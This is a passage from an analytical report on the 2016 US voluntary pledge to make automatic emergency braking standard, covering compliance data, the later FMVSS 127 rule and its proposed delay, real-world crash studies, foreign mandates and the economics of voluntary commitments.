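| Jaguar Land Rover | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 75 | 99 |
| Porsche | 0 | 8 | 38 | 55 | 59 | 70 | 96 |
| Maserati | 30 | 27 | 69 | 48 | 72 | 71 | 96 |

An asterisk marks a figure that IIHS carried over from an earlier report. "95+" means IIHS gave no exact share above the threshold. Some figures leave out cars with manual gearboxes.

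In 2019 NHTSA credited Audi, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo with meeting the commitment three years early, though Mercedes-Benz and Tesla had been above 95 percent since the first report. These are mostly luxury brands, whose buyers could more easily afford the cost. The companies that met the commitment in 2020 are more impressive, because they include Toyota, Hyundai and other makers of ordinary family cars. Ford went from 6 percent to 91 percent in two years, so a large company could make the change quickly once it decided to.

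Five companies were still below half in 2020: Fiat Chrysler, General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati and Mitsubishi. Jaguar Land Rover and Mitsubishi were closer than their figures suggest, because Jaguar Land Rover's shortfall was at least partly a reporting problem and Consumer Reports had already found AEB standard on all of Mitsubishi's 2021 models. Maserati sells few cars, so the main shortfalls were at Fiat Chrysler, with 14 percent, and General Motors, with 47 percent.

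Neither was breaking its promise, because the letters set no interim targets. A company could do very little for six years and conform in the seventh. Stellantis went from 43 percent to 96 percent in a single year, and General Motors went from 73 percent to 98 percent in the last year available. In 2021, General Motors left 42 percent of its vehicles without conforming AEB. At its 2017 production rate of 2.8 million vehicles a year, that would be nearly 1.2 million vehicles.

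The late finishers also provide some evidence that the deadline mattered. General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati and Porsche were between 70 and 75 percent in 2022, and all four passed 95 percent in the deadline year, Maserati and Porsche by only one percentage point. If these companies had only been responding to customer demand, it would be a strange coincidence for all four to reach the target that year. Normal redesign schedules could explain part of the jump, and so could NHTSA's proposal of a binding rule in May 2023, although three-quarters of the production year had passed by then.

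### The heavier vehicles

Only five of the twenty companies make vehicles of 8,501 to 10,000 pounds for the American market. This class includes the Ford F-250 Super Duty, the Chevrolet Silverado 2500HD and the Mercedes-Benz Sprinter 2500 van. Progress was slower in this class, and the record is less complete.

| Carmaker | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 62% | about 75% | 76% | 78% | not given |
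| General Motors | 0% | not given | not given | 6% | not given |
| Mercedes-Benz | 0% | not given | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Nissan | 9% | 12% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stellantis | 11% | 13% | 34% | 47% | 100% |

On December 2, 2026, IIHS announced that carmakers had met the final goal. Stellantis was the last of the five to do so by IIHS's count, having reported to the docket that every vehicle it built in this class between September 2025 and August 2026 had AEB. IIHS counted General Motors as having finished earlier, though only 6 percent of GM's heavy vehicles had AEB when IIHS first said the company met the threshold.

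That is possible because IIHS reads the pledge as having no separate target for the heavier class. On its reading, a company had to equip 95 percent of all its vehicles up to 10,000 pounds, and it didn't matter which ones. If *h* is the heavy share of a company's output, *L* the share of its lighter vehicles with AEB and *H* the share of its heavy vehicles with AEB, the company conforms when

(1 − *h*)*L* + *hH* ≥ 0.95

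A company that makes 1,000,000 vehicles, 50,000 of them heavy, could reach exactly 95 percent by fitting AEB to all 950,000 lighter vehicles and none of the heavy ones. If the heavier class had its own 95 percent target, the company would have to equip 47,500 heavy vehicles.

A company that leaves AEB off some of its lighter vehicles can leave it off fewer heavy ones. With AEB on 98 percent of its lighter vehicles, the company in this example would need it on 38 percent of its heavy ones to pass. General Motors had AEB on 98 percent of its lighter vehicles and 6 percent of its heavy ones in 2023, so it could pass only if heavy vehicles made up no more than about 3 percent of its output.

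The wording of the letters gives IIHS some support. They define "substantially all" as 95 percent of the vehicles a company makes for sale in the United States, without dividing them by weight. But the clause on deadlines sets one date for vehicles of 8,500 pounds or less and another for those "between 8,501 and 10,000 lbs." If the second target had covered the whole fleet, the natural wording would have been "10,000 pounds or less".

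In its letter, Honda promised even more clearly that if it ever sold vehicles in the heavier class, AEB would be standard on "substantially all such vehicles". Honda didn't make any, so the clause never applied, but it shows how one signatory understood the template.

NHTSA understood it the same way. Its 2016 fact sheet said AEB would be on "virtually all trucks" in the heavier class by September 2025, and the agency repeated this separate commitment in the Federal Register (2017) notice refusing the consumer groups' petition. In its announcements for 2020 and 2022, IIHS also described the heavier vehicles as a further stage with its own date. In its announcement for 2023, however, IIHS applied the fleet-wide calculation to both heavy vehicles and cars with manual gearboxes. For manual cars, this is even harder to reconcile with the letters, which promise AEB on "substantially all such vehicles"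 by the later date.

The pledge is better read as setting a separate target, and the choice of reading affects whether it succeeded. Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Stellantis met the pledge on either reading. Ford and General Motors met it on IIHS's reading, but IIHS gave no 2026 figure for their heavy vehicles, and the letters allowed them to stop reporting once they had conformed. They may have equipped nearly all of these vehicles since 2023. Interpreting the pledge was left to IIHS, which had helped broker it, whereas a regulator or court would interpret a binding rule.

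IIHS's president, David Harkey, said the companies deserved credit for going "above and beyond their original commitment". He also advised that, until the federal standard takes effect, buyers check the specifications or ask the dealer whether a vehicle comes with AEB.

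## The binding rule that followed

In November 2021, almost five years after NHTSA had declined to start a rulemaking on AEB, Congress ordered one. The infrastructure law President Biden signed that month told the Department of Transportation to set minimum performance standards for crash avoidance technology and to require forward collision warning and AEB on all new passenger vehicles. Members of Congress had put the same requirement in two earlier bills, from 2020 and 2021, according to the *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) from Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of consumer, medical and safety groups and insurers.

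Congress required a system that warns the driver, and then brakes, when the car is closing too quickly on a vehicle or object ahead, but it left NHTSA to choose the test speeds and pass marks. NHTSA based the pedestrian requirement on its general powers under the 1966 Act. A later administration therefore could not easily drop the AEB requirement, but it would probably have more freedom to soften the tests.

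NHTSA published its proposal in June 2023 and received more than 1,000 comments, about 970 of them from individuals. The final rule of May 2024 kept most of the proposal.

### What FMVSS 127 requires

The standard covers cars, vans, pickups and buses rated at 10,000 pounds or less, the same upper limit as the pledge.

| | The pledge | FMVSS 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of vehicles | 95 percent, after exemptions | All |
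| Stopped vehicle ahead, driver does nothing | Lose more than 10 mph from 12 or 25 mph, or more than 5 mph from both | No contact from 6 to 50 mph |
| Stopped vehicle ahead, driver brakes too weakly | No requirement | No contact from 43 to 62 mph |
| Slower vehicle ahead | Warning only | No contact from 25 to 50 mph, or from 43 to 62 mph if the driver brakes too weakly |
| Vehicle ahead slows down | Warning only | No contact when both start at 31 or 50 mph |
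| Pedestrians | No requirement | No contact in tests at up to 40 mph, in daylight and darkness |
| Speeds at which the system must brake | No general range | 6 to 90 mph for vehicles, 6 to 45 mph for pedestrians |
| Braking for no reason | No requirement | Two tests |
| Faults | No requirement | The system must detect them and alert the driver |

The 62 mph figure applies only when the driver is already braking, but not hard enough. If the driver does nothing, the car must avoid contact at up to 50 mph. That is still far beyond the pledge, because a car that stops from 50 mph loses more than six times as much energy as one that slows from 25 to 15 mph.

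The hardest test with a vehicle ahead may be the one in which that vehicle slows down. Both cars travel at 50 mph, as little as 12 metres (about half a second) apart, before the one in front brakes at up to half the acceleration of gravity.

In the pedestrian tests, a mannequin crosses the road, stands in it or walks along it. In one daylight version, it emerges from behind parked vehicles. The night tests use both low and high beams.

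The standard is much looser above the test speeds. At 80 mph, a car must brake automatically when a collision with another vehicle is imminent, but it does not have to avoid the collision or slow by any particular amount.

To check for false alarms, testers drive the car over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and between two parked vehicles. The system must not brake significantly in either case. Carmakers cannot fit a switch whose only purpose is to turn AEB off, except on police vehicles. They can let another setting, such as a towing mode, disable AEB if it would not be safe in that setting.

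### Why NHTSA stopped relying on the pledge

In 2017 NHTSA had argued that the pledge and the ratings would bring benefits similar to a rule's. In 2024 it wrote that voluntary measures should "supplement rather than substitute for" its standards. By then the pledge had achieved what it set out to do, since about 90 percent of light vehicles built in 2022 had AEB. But NHTSA objected that the pledge did not ensure good enough performance. The pledge's test went only up to 25 mph, and the vast majority of deaths and injuries happen at higher speeds.

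The agency's crash data for 2019 support this. Of the 1,798 deaths in crashes in which a car or light truck rear-ended another vehicle, only 16 happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less. Those roads accounted for about 5 percent of the injuries. Cars often crash well below the speed limit, so these figures understate the number of low-speed crashes, but few such crashes kill anyone.

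The new standard has a similar gap at higher speeds. Roads with limits of 65 mph or more accounted for 38 percent of the deaths, and many crashes there may happen at speeds above those tested.

NHTSA's criticism applies to the minimum the pledge guaranteed, which many carmakers had exceeded. The agency itself cited an IIHS estimate that AEB halves rear-end crashes. But carmakers did not have to match the better systems. About 65 percent of new vehicles met the tests in NHTSA's ratings programme, which suggests that roughly a quarter had AEB that counted toward the pledge but did not meet those tests.

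The agency doubted that ratings would close this gap, especially for pedestrian AEB. It also argued that the technology had matured since 2016. Many cars from model years 2019 and 2020 had repeatedly avoided hitting both the test vehicle and the mannequin at higher speeds than the agency's existing procedures required.

### The estimated benefits and costs

NHTSA estimates that the standard will save at least 362 lives and mitigate 24,321 injuries a year. Those 362 deaths are about 6 percent of the almost 5,900 in 2019 from the two kinds of crash the standard addresses, in which the front of a car or light truck hits a pedestrian or the rear of another vehicle.

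NHTSA estimates the cost at $354 million a year in 2020 dollars. About $282 million is for better software on every vehicle, and the other $72 million is for adding radar to the 5 percent of vehicles that would otherwise lack the necessary hardware. The total is about $23 per vehicle, according to *Department of Transportation, National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. These figures imply about $18 of software per vehicle and about $93 for each added radar.

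The pledge probably helped keep the cost low. Carmakers had already put sensors and braking controls on nearly all their vehicles, so NHTSA could treat the standard mainly as a software upgrade.

NHTSA valued the benefits over the vehicles' lifetimes at $6.2 billion to $7.6 billion, depending on the discount rate. The industry disputed the agency's cost estimate of $23 per vehicle, but even on the lower benefit figure, the cost could be 17 times as high, or about $400 per vehicle, before it exceeded the benefits. At $23, the standard would cost more than it was worth only if the systems did not improve safety as much as promised, for example because they caused new crashes by braking unexpectedly.

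### The dispute over zero contact

Carmakers supported AEB in general but objected to how much the proposal demanded. Their main trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, argued that requiring cars to avoid all contact in the tests was impracticable. It expected the requirement to cause more false braking, make cars unstable and take control away from drivers. Manufacturers also said NHTSA was wrong to assume that most vehicles had the necessary hardware, and asked for up to eight years to comply so they could make changes during normal redesigns.

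Suppliers disagreed about the zero-contact requirement. ZF and Aptiv sided with the carmakers. Luminar and Adasky, which make sensors and stood to sell more of them, said current technology could meet it.

Several opponents preferred a hybrid standard that would require no contact at lower speeds and enough braking at higher speeds to make serious injury unlikely. This has some appeal because a collision at 3 mph does little harm. But a car that barely avoids the obstacle on a dry test track may hit it at a much higher speed on a wet road, so requiring zero contact in the test also provides a margin for worse conditions.

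NHTSA made some concessions in the final rule. It gave carmakers five years to comply instead of three or four, added radar to its cost estimate, and set upper limits on the speeds at which AEB must work, but it kept the no-contact requirement.

Both sides relied on NHTSA's tests of six vehicles in 2023. All but one avoided a stopped car in every run at up to 31 mph. At 37 mph only the Toyota Corolla Hybrid and the Mazda CX-90 did so, and at 50 mph only the Corolla did. The BMW iX hit the test vehicle in two of five runs at 25 mph, almost without slowing. But it avoided contact in every run at up to 50 mph when its regenerative braking (which slows an electric car by recharging the battery) was at the highest setting.

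The pedestrian results varied just as much. The Corolla avoided the mannequin at every speed tested, but in the test with a mannequin walking along a dark road, the Nissan Pathfinder hit it at every speed, even with its high beams on.

When the Alliance petitioned NHTSA to reconsider the final rule, it pointed out that even the Corolla sometimes failed. In the hardest test, with the car ahead braking from 50 mph, the Corolla made contact in three of five runs, though never at more than about 3 mph. NHTSA (2024) replied that one vehicle, the Corolla, had been able to meet the requirements even though its maker had not designed it to meet them and it cost less than the average new car.

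FMVSS 127 allows no failed runs, so the Corolla's record does not meet the standard. The petitioners proposed letting a car pass if it succeeded in, say, five of seven runs, but the Corolla would have failed that test too because it had already made contact three times. It would have passed under their other proposal, to tolerate contact at up to 6 mph.

NHTSA also made a broader legal argument that the 1966 Act lets it force companies to develop better technology, so a standard can be practicable even if no existing car passes every test. The agency had largely stopped using this power after losing court cases in the 1970s. NHTSA also cited an IIHS test in which vehicles approached a stationary car at 43.5 mph. The share that avoided contact in every run rose from 10 percent for 2023 models to 56 percent for 2024 models.

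The Alliance also argued that the 2023 results could not support the standard because carmakers had designed those vehicles only to meet the 2016 pledge. The claim is self-serving, and most of the vehicles performed far better than the pledge required. But if the claim is even partly true, it supports the consumer groups' warning that a weak target would hold the technology back.

NHTSA addressed false braking less completely. Its two tests, one with a steel plate and one with a pair of parked cars, cover common causes of false alarms, but drivers meet many other situations. The standard tests much more thoroughly for failures to brake than for false braking. A carmaker struggling to pass the tests for failures to brake could make its system more sensitive and still pass both false-braking tests.

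### From petitions to a suspended lawsuit

The Alliance, Toyota, Volkswagen and the small sports-car maker Glickenhaus petitioned NHTSA to reconsider. The agency responded on November 26, 2024, and changed only details. It corrected a pedestrian test that was accidentally too strict for very narrow vehicles, and clarified where the visual warning must appear and how to measure the audible one.

NHTSA rejected requests to allow low-speed contact, repeated runs and an off switch. Glickenhaus had asked for an exemption for cars with manual gearboxes, which the pledge had given extra time. NHTSA refused because manual cars with AEB were already widely available.

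The agency also declined to define when a collision is "imminent" or what it means for a system to "operate", though it removed "imminent" from the test for vehicles ahead. This may be one of the standard's weaker points in law. The 1966 Act requires objective terms, and it is unclear how a carmaker could prove that its system brakes as required at 80 mph without a test at that speed.

Harris and colleagues report that the Alliance's president, John Bozzella, called the answer "a disastrous decision" that would make cars more expensive and frustrate drivers without really improving safety. On January 17, 2025, the group asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review the standard. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Petition for Review* (2025) is a brief formal request that does not include the grounds for the challenge.

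Three days later President Trump took office and froze new regulations. NHTSA postponed the effective date of the November amendments. On February 24 the Department of Transportation asked the court to suspend the case while the department reviewed the standard. The Alliance did not object, and the court agreed four days later.

Suspending the case suited both sides. The government no longer had to defend a standard it might change, and the Alliance could hope that a new rulemaking would give it what a court might not. As a result, no judge has decided whether zero contact is practicable. The September 2029 deadline stayed in place, but in March 2026 the department told the court that it was preparing to propose extending it by two years.

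### The proposal to wait until 2031

NHTSA published that proposal on November 24, 2026. It would move major carmakers' deadline to September 2031 and give small manufacturers and companies that finish or modify vehicles until September 2032. It would also clarify how far test speeds may vary and add a procedure for checking that a system detects its own faults.

The agency's main evidence is its preliminary testing of model year 2025 cars, which had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. It argues that more time would keep carmakers from releasing technology before it is ready. Its announcement gives no pass rates or impact speeds, so it is hard to tell how far the cars fell short.

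It isn't surprising that the 2025 models failed the tests. Carmakers had largely designed them by the time NHTSA adopted the standard in May 2024, and the agency had allowed five years to comply because most cars could not yet pass. The tests show that the technology was not ready in 2025, but they are weak evidence about whether it can be ready in 2029.

NHTSA's claim that progress has disappointed is also hard to reconcile with the gains it cited in 2024. Both could be true, since the IIHS figures cover braking for a stationary car at 43.5 mph, not for pedestrians at night. Without the detailed results, the case for a delay seems plausible but unproven.

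Besides reopening the deadline, NHTSA is asking for comments and performance data on whether the standard is practicable, how often systems brake for no reason, and how dangerous unexpected braking is. These were the industry's main objections in 2023. The public has 60 days to respond after the proposal appears in the Federal Register, and the responses could lead NHTSA to weaken the tests in a later rulemaking.

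Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and urged NHTSA not to weaken the standard. Its president, Cathy Chase, found it "particularly confounding" that the same department was speeding up the approval of autonomous vehicles, which also depend on automatic braking. The comparison is partly fair, but a driverless taxi can carry far more expensive sensors than a family car. Chase also noted that 90 percent of new cars already have some form of AEB. That is weak evidence that they can meet FMVSS 127, for the same reasons NHTSA gave when it stopped relying on the pledge.

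The National Consumers League (2026) also opposed the delay. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save 362 lives a year, so a two-year delay would lead to roughly 724 more deaths if no carmaker improved its cars before it had to. The real figure should be lower, because NHTSA expected many models to comply early as companies redesigned them. It would be lower still if some carmakers could not have met the 2029 deadline.

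Expecting a delay can slow progress. Well before NHTSA proposed extending the deadline by two years, it had announced the plan in its regulatory agenda, according to *NHTSA Delays Implementing Updates to the Five-Star Safety Ratings Program (NCAP)*, a briefing by the law firm Sidley. A company that expects the deadline to move has less reason to pay for an early redesign, and its slower progress then becomes an argument for moving the deadline.

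A binding rule can require far more than an industry would offer, but only if the government keeps supporting it for years after adopting it. The carmakers never agreed to protect pedestrians or to avoid contact at 50 mph, and NHTSA required both over their objections. The long lead time that made those requirements more practicable also put the deadline after the next presidential election, which gave a new administration time to reconsider the rule.

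Delay is common at NHTSA even when Congress has ordered a rule. According to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026), Congress ordered 22 rules from the agency between 2012 and 2015, and by 2022 the agency had finished only six, all of them late. Its staff has also fallen from a peak of 790 employees in 2024 to 554 in January 2026.

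## Whether the pledge was faster than a rule

When NHTSA and IIHS launched the pledge in March 2016, their main argument for it was speed. NHTSA estimated that AEB would become standard three years sooner than under a rule, and IIHS estimated that this head start would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries.

The three-year estimate is the gap between the pledge's main deadline, 2022, and 2025, which NHTSA thought was the earliest realistic date for a rule. When NHTSA refused the consumer groups' petition in January 2017, it put the gain at "as many as three years, and possibly longer", citing only the press release that had launched the pledge. Neither the refusal nor the press release includes a schedule showing why a rule would take until 2025.

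### How IIHS estimated the benefits

An estimate of crashes prevented has roughly this form, added up over the years *t*:

crashes prevented = Σ *e* × *C*ₜ × (*s*ₜ − *b*ₜ)

Here *e* is the share of rear-end crashes that AEB prevents, *C*ₜ is the number of rear-end crashes that would otherwise happen in a year, *s*ₜ is the share of cars on the road that have AEB, and *b*ₜ is the share that would have had it without the pledge.

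In 2016 IIHS set *e* at 40 percent. In 2023 it raised its estimate to 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries prevented by 2025, citing research that AEB cuts rear-end crashes by half. But raising *e* from 40 to 50 percent would only increase the original figures to 35,000 and 15,000, so IIHS must have changed something else. It didn't say what in its announcements, and it didn't give *b*ₜ, the counterfactual.

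By a rough calculation, the pledge needs to have added AEB to only about one in ten of the new vehicles sold over three years to prevent 28,000 rear-end crashes. If AEB prevents 40 percent of such crashes, the vehicles that gained it would otherwise have caused 70,000, which is about 3 percent of the 2.4 million that police recorded in 2016. Americans buy about 17 million new cars and light trucks a year, or 6.5 percent of those on the road, so the vehicles sold over a three-year period do about 29 percent of one year's driving during that period. The required 3 percent is about a tenth of that.

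If IIHS calculated its figure this way, it expected most new cars to have AEB by 2022 even without the pledge. The estimate is therefore more modest than "three years sooner" suggests. It is also conservative because it stops at 2025, although the extra vehicles will keep preventing crashes for as long as people drive them.

### What AEB does in real crashes

The 40 percent figure has held up well. IIHS has repeatedly compared police-reported crash rates for vehicles with and without AEB, and most of its results show reductions of 40 to 55 percent. According to F&I Magazine, a study of crashes in 25 states from 2017 to 2020 found that pickups with AEB had 43 percent fewer rear-end crashes.

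The largest studies come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, analyses data pooled by carmakers and NHTSA. Fortune (2022) reported that in the first study, cars with AEB had 49 percent fewer rear-end crashes and 53 percent fewer rear-end crashes with injuries. Cars with forward collision warning alone had only 16 percent fewer crashes, so most of the benefit comes from the braking.

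The latest edition, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), uses records of 98 million vehicles from nine carmakers, from model years 2015 to 2023. MITRE matched the vehicles' identification numbers to police reports from 16 states and found that 7.7 million of them had been in crashes.

The records do not include distance driven, so PARTS estimates exposure from crashes that AEB should not affect, in which another vehicle hits the car from behind. Suppose cars without AEB hit the vehicle ahead 100 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind. If cars with AEB hit the vehicle ahead 51 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind, the estimated reduction is 49 percent. PARTS then adjusts for driver age, alcohol, weather, speed limit, vehicle type and other factors.

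One weakness is that AEB may also affect the comparison crashes, since a car that brakes suddenly is easier to hit from behind. But if AEB made those crashes 5 percent more common, the true reduction would still be about 46 percent. PARTS also has data only on whether a car left the factory with AEB, not on whether the driver had switched it off. If some drivers had, the estimate would understate how well AEB works.

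| Severity of crash | AEB: fewer rear-end crashes (95% interval) | Pedestrian AEB: fewer crashes with people outside vehicles (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49.1% (48.5 to 49.7) | 8.5% (3.6 to 13.2), injury crashes only |
| Moderate injury or worse | 55.3% (53.8 to 56.8) | 7.9% (2.1 to 13.3) |
| Serious injury or death | 41.8% (36.2 to 46.9) | 10.0% (1.5 to 17.8) |

AEB prevents a smaller share of the worst rear-end crashes than of those with moderate injuries. PARTS suggests that the worst crashes more often involve high speeds or impaired drivers. It tried to estimate the effect on deaths alone but had too few cases for a stable result.

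PARTS found a reduction in pedestrian crashes only about a third as large as the 25 to 27 percent that NHTSA cited from IIHS, although PARTS also counted cyclists and people on scooters. Darkness may explain much of why the effect was small. IIHS found that pedestrian AEB cut crashes by about a third in daylight or under street lights, but made no difference on unlit roads.

Evidence about high speeds is limited because police reports rarely record how fast a car was going. PARTS found that the benefit of automatic braking varied with the speed limit when it counted all rear-end crashes, but could not detect such a difference among injury crashes.

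The systems have improved, though less on the road than on the test track. *Automatic Emergency Braking*, by the motorists' association AAA, reports that 2024 models avoided every collision in its tests at up to 35 mph, while 2017 and 2018 models avoided 51 percent. In the PARTS data, the reduction in rear-end crashes rose only from 45.5 percent for model years 2015 to 2017 to 51.6 percent for 2021 to 2023. So even the early systems were preventing nearly half of these crashes. Many of the remaining crashes probably happen in conditions that the tests don't cover.

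None of this is visible in the national death toll. NHTSA counted 35,092 crash deaths in 2015 and estimated 36,640 for 2025, the latter figure reported in Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026). Rear-end crashes cause too few deaths, and too much else changed over the decade, for the totals to be a good measure of AEB's effect.

### A rule begun in January 2016

The pledge was six to eight years faster than FMVSS 127, the rule that NHTSA eventually wrote. Carmakers met the pledge's main target in the production year that ended in August 2023, while the rule takes effect in September 2029, or in 2031 if the latest proposal goes through.

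But the whole gap can't be counted in the pledge's favor, because the pledge may have helped delay the rule. NHTSA cited the carmakers' commitments as a reason not to start a rulemaking in 2017. The pledge and the rule also require very different things, and a weaker standard would have needed less time.

It is fairer to compare the pledge with a rule that NHTSA might have begun in January 2016, when the consumer groups petitioned for one. The agency said rules often took six to ten years from research to full implementation, so this one would have been in force between January 2022 and January 2026. The rule would have been at least eight months faster than the pledge at the early end of that range, and two and a half to three years slower at the late end. NHTSA's claim of three years is therefore based on nearly the slowest case in the agency's own range.

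The work might have gone faster than that, because NHTSA had been studying automatic braking since about 2010 and had already done much of the research. Adding Foxx's three to four years for writing a rule to the three or four years that NHTSA later proposed to give carmakers to comply gives a compliance date between 2022 and 2024.

NHTSA's record on other rules, however, suggests that a car rule would have been slower than the pledge. The closest comparison is its unfinished rule on AEB for heavy trucks, which it did not propose until mid-2023, nearly eight years after agreeing to start work. In the same year it withdrew its proposal on radio communication between cars, another of its priorities in 2017. A car rule might have fared better, since carmakers had already accepted the technology. But to have one in force by 2022, NHTSA would have had to work much faster under the first Trump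 administration than it did on its stated priorities.

The three-year claim is plausible, but it was not a cautious estimate. On NHTSA's own range, it does not hold for the heavier pickups and vans. The pledge gave those vehicles until the production year that ended in August 2026, and even a ten-year rulemaking would have finished by then. A rule would also have covered every vehicle in the class.

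### What else was pushing carmakers

The comparison depends on how quickly AEB would have spread without the pledge, as well as on when a rule would have come. AEB was already spreading before the pledge, and carmakers had several other reasons to fit it.

By 2024, automatic braking hardware had clearly become cheap enough for ordinary cars. NHTSA's estimates that year implied that adding a radar cost about $93. The pledge may have helped lower the cost by guaranteeing suppliers a large market.

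Ratings were another influence on automakers. In December 2015, NHTSA proposed letting automatic braking raise a car's overall score, rather than only listing it as a recommended technology. IIHS already required automatic braking for its top award and kept adding harder tests. Automotive Fleet dates the first IIHS pedestrian test to 2019 and the night test to 2022.

Comparing AEB that detects pedestrians with AEB that detects cars helps to separate the effect of ratings from that of the pledge. The pledge did not mention pedestrians, yet by 2023 Consumer Reports said that new cars' standard AEB typically detected them. IIHS gives its own pedestrian tests part of the credit. The comparison is imperfect, because a camera that carmakers install to detect cars can often detect people too, but it shows that a feature can become common without anyone promising it.

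By contrast, IIHS did not rate crash prevention systems on heavy pickups and cargo vans until October 2026, although the pledge covered many of these vehicles. Adoption was slow, and only one of 11 models in the first ratings earned a good score for avoiding other vehicles, as CollisionWeek (2026) reported. Carmakers did the minimum for longer when they had a pledge to meet but no ratings to compete on.

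Under NHTSA's ratings, electronic stability control and rear visibility systems stalled at about 70 percent of new vehicles, and in both cases a binding rule brought the technology to the rest. The remaining buyers are the hardest to reach through ratings because they choose on price or buy models that sell well whatever their rating.

The pledge probably mattered most for the four late finishers (General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati and Porsche). They were close to that level in 2022 and rose above 95 percent only in the deadline year. For General Motors alone, at its 2017 output, the increase amounts to about 700,000 vehicles a year.

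About 90 percent of the light vehicles built in 2022 already had AEB, so the rush at the deadline involved at most about a tenth of the market. IIHS's original estimate happens to imply the same share. A tenth may understate the pledge's whole effect, because companies that finished early, such as Ford, may also have moved sooner than they would have without it. But it would be wrong to credit the pledge with all the AEB that carmakers installed after 2016.

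### Mandates in Europe, Japan and Australia

Other governments required AEB: the European Union in its General Safety Regulation of 2019, Japan in amendments to its vehicle standards, and Australia in Australian Design Rule 98. All three rely on UN Regulation No. 152, an international standard that came into force in January 2020. The three governments applied the requirement to newly introduced models first and gave models already on sale more time.

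| | New models | All new cars | Pedestrian AEB on all new cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pledge | No separate date | 95 percent in the year to August 2023 | Not included |
| European Union | July 2022 | July 2024 | July 2026 |
| Australia | March 2023 | March 2025 | August 2026 |
| Japan, domestic models | November 2021 | December 2025 | December 2025 |
| Japan, imported models | July 2024 | July 2026 | July 2026 |
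| FMVSS 127 | No separate date | September 2029 (2031 proposed) | September 2029 (2031 proposed) |

The pledge led to near-universal AEB sooner than any of these mandates, but less than a year sooner than the European one, which set a much stricter standard. Under the UN regulation, a car must avoid a stationary vehicle at speeds up to about 25 mph, and must at least slow down substantially at speeds between that and 37 mph. The pledge allowed a car to hit a stationary vehicle at 15 mph. The regulation also covers pedestrians, though it tests for them in good light and at lower speeds than FMVSS 127 does.

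Europe's example also suggests that most of the American delay came before the rulemaking started. The European Commission proposed its regulation in May 2018, and the braking requirement reached all new cars a little over six years later. NHTSA proposed FMVSS 127 in June 2023, five years after the Commission's proposal, and the deadline for compliance is also a little over six years after the proposal. NHTSA was not slow by this measure, since its standard is far more demanding.

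A moderate rule along European lines was therefore a real alternative to the pledge. If NHTSA had proposed one in 2017 and kept to Europe's pace, the rule would have covered all new cars in 2023, the same year carmakers met the pledge. NHTSA's record with truck AEB makes it doubtful that the agency would have kept that pace, but the obstacle was the American regulatory process and its politics rather than the technology.

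### The price of a lower standard

The best estimate is that the pledge brought AEB to nearly all new light vehicles up to three years before NHTSA would have required it. It made a difference to perhaps a tenth of those vehicles, or somewhat more. Whether that was worth accepting a weak standard depends on which crashes matter most.

For ordinary rear-end crashes, it was worth accepting weaker AEB to get it into cars sooner. In the PARTS data, AEB from 2015 to 2017 cuts a car's rear-end crashes by 45.5 percent compared with no AEB, and systems from 2021 to 2023 cut them by a further 6 percentage points. Adding basic AEB to one car therefore prevents about as many crashes as upgrading seven cars from basic to newer AEB, so a regulator that cares mainly about the number of crashes should put speed first.

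The comparison is different for deaths, because the pledge did not require AEB to work for pedestrians or at high speeds. If basic AEB prevents 36 percent of deaths in rear-end crashes, putting it in every car would prevent about 650 deaths a year, based on the 2019 toll. PARTS found a 36 percent reduction in serious and fatal crashes for its oldest group of models, but applying it to deaths is a generous assumption, since nobody has measured the effect on deaths alone. On that assumption, a three-year head start for a tenth of new vehicles would save roughly 195 lives over the vehicles' lifetimes. NHTSA expects FMVSS 127 to save 362 lives for each year's new vehicles, so if the pledge delayed an equally effective standard by more than about six months, the delay caused more deaths than the pledge prevented. If the pledge gave a quarter of new vehicles that head start, the break-even delay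 would be 16 months.

The pledge probably did not delay a rule in 2016, when a standard like FMVSS 127 was not yet achievable. NHTSA based its conclusion that the technology had matured on cars from model years 2019 and 2020. Any delay would have done more damage between then and November 2021, when Congress ordered a rule. NHTSA had promised in 2017 to keep checking whether it needed to regulate, but carmakers' steady progress toward a target set in 2016 gave it little reason to ask whether the target was still good enough.

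## Why competing firms keep or break voluntary promises

Economists usually explain a voluntary commitment by comparing what it costs a firm to join with what it expects to lose by refusing. Most of this research is about pollution, because governments have signed hundreds of voluntary agreements with polluters since the early 1990s. The same reasoning applies wherever safety costs money and a government might legislate.

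### The threat of a law

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled a firm that can either accept a voluntary standard or refuse and risk a law. The firm accepts if the standard costs no more than the law would, weighted by the chance that the law passes. With private gains added, the condition is

*V* ≤ *pL* + *G*

Here *V* is the cost of meeting the voluntary standard, *p* is the probability of a law if the firm refuses, *L* is the cost of complying with that law, and *G* is what the firm gains by joining, which might be extra sales, better ratings, lower legal liability or lighter supervision. Innes and Sam (2008) describe an American environmental programme, Performance Track, that rewarded members with less frequent reporting and more flexible air permits.

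In a hypothetical case, a law would cost a firm 100 and has a 0.6 probability of passing, while a voluntary standard would bring the firm private gains of 20. The firm will accept the standard if it costs up to 80. If the law's probability falls to 0.1, the limit falls to 30. The firm would then reject a standard costing 50 that it would have accepted before, even though the technology and its price had not changed.

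Part of that ceiling may not depend on the agreement. If customers would pay for the safety feature anyway, the firm would spend up to 20 on it without the agreement, and only spending above 20 would depend on the threat.

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, found that a greater chance of legislation generally leads to a stricter voluntary standard. If that chance is high enough, the standard can, but doesn't always, reach the level that is best for society.

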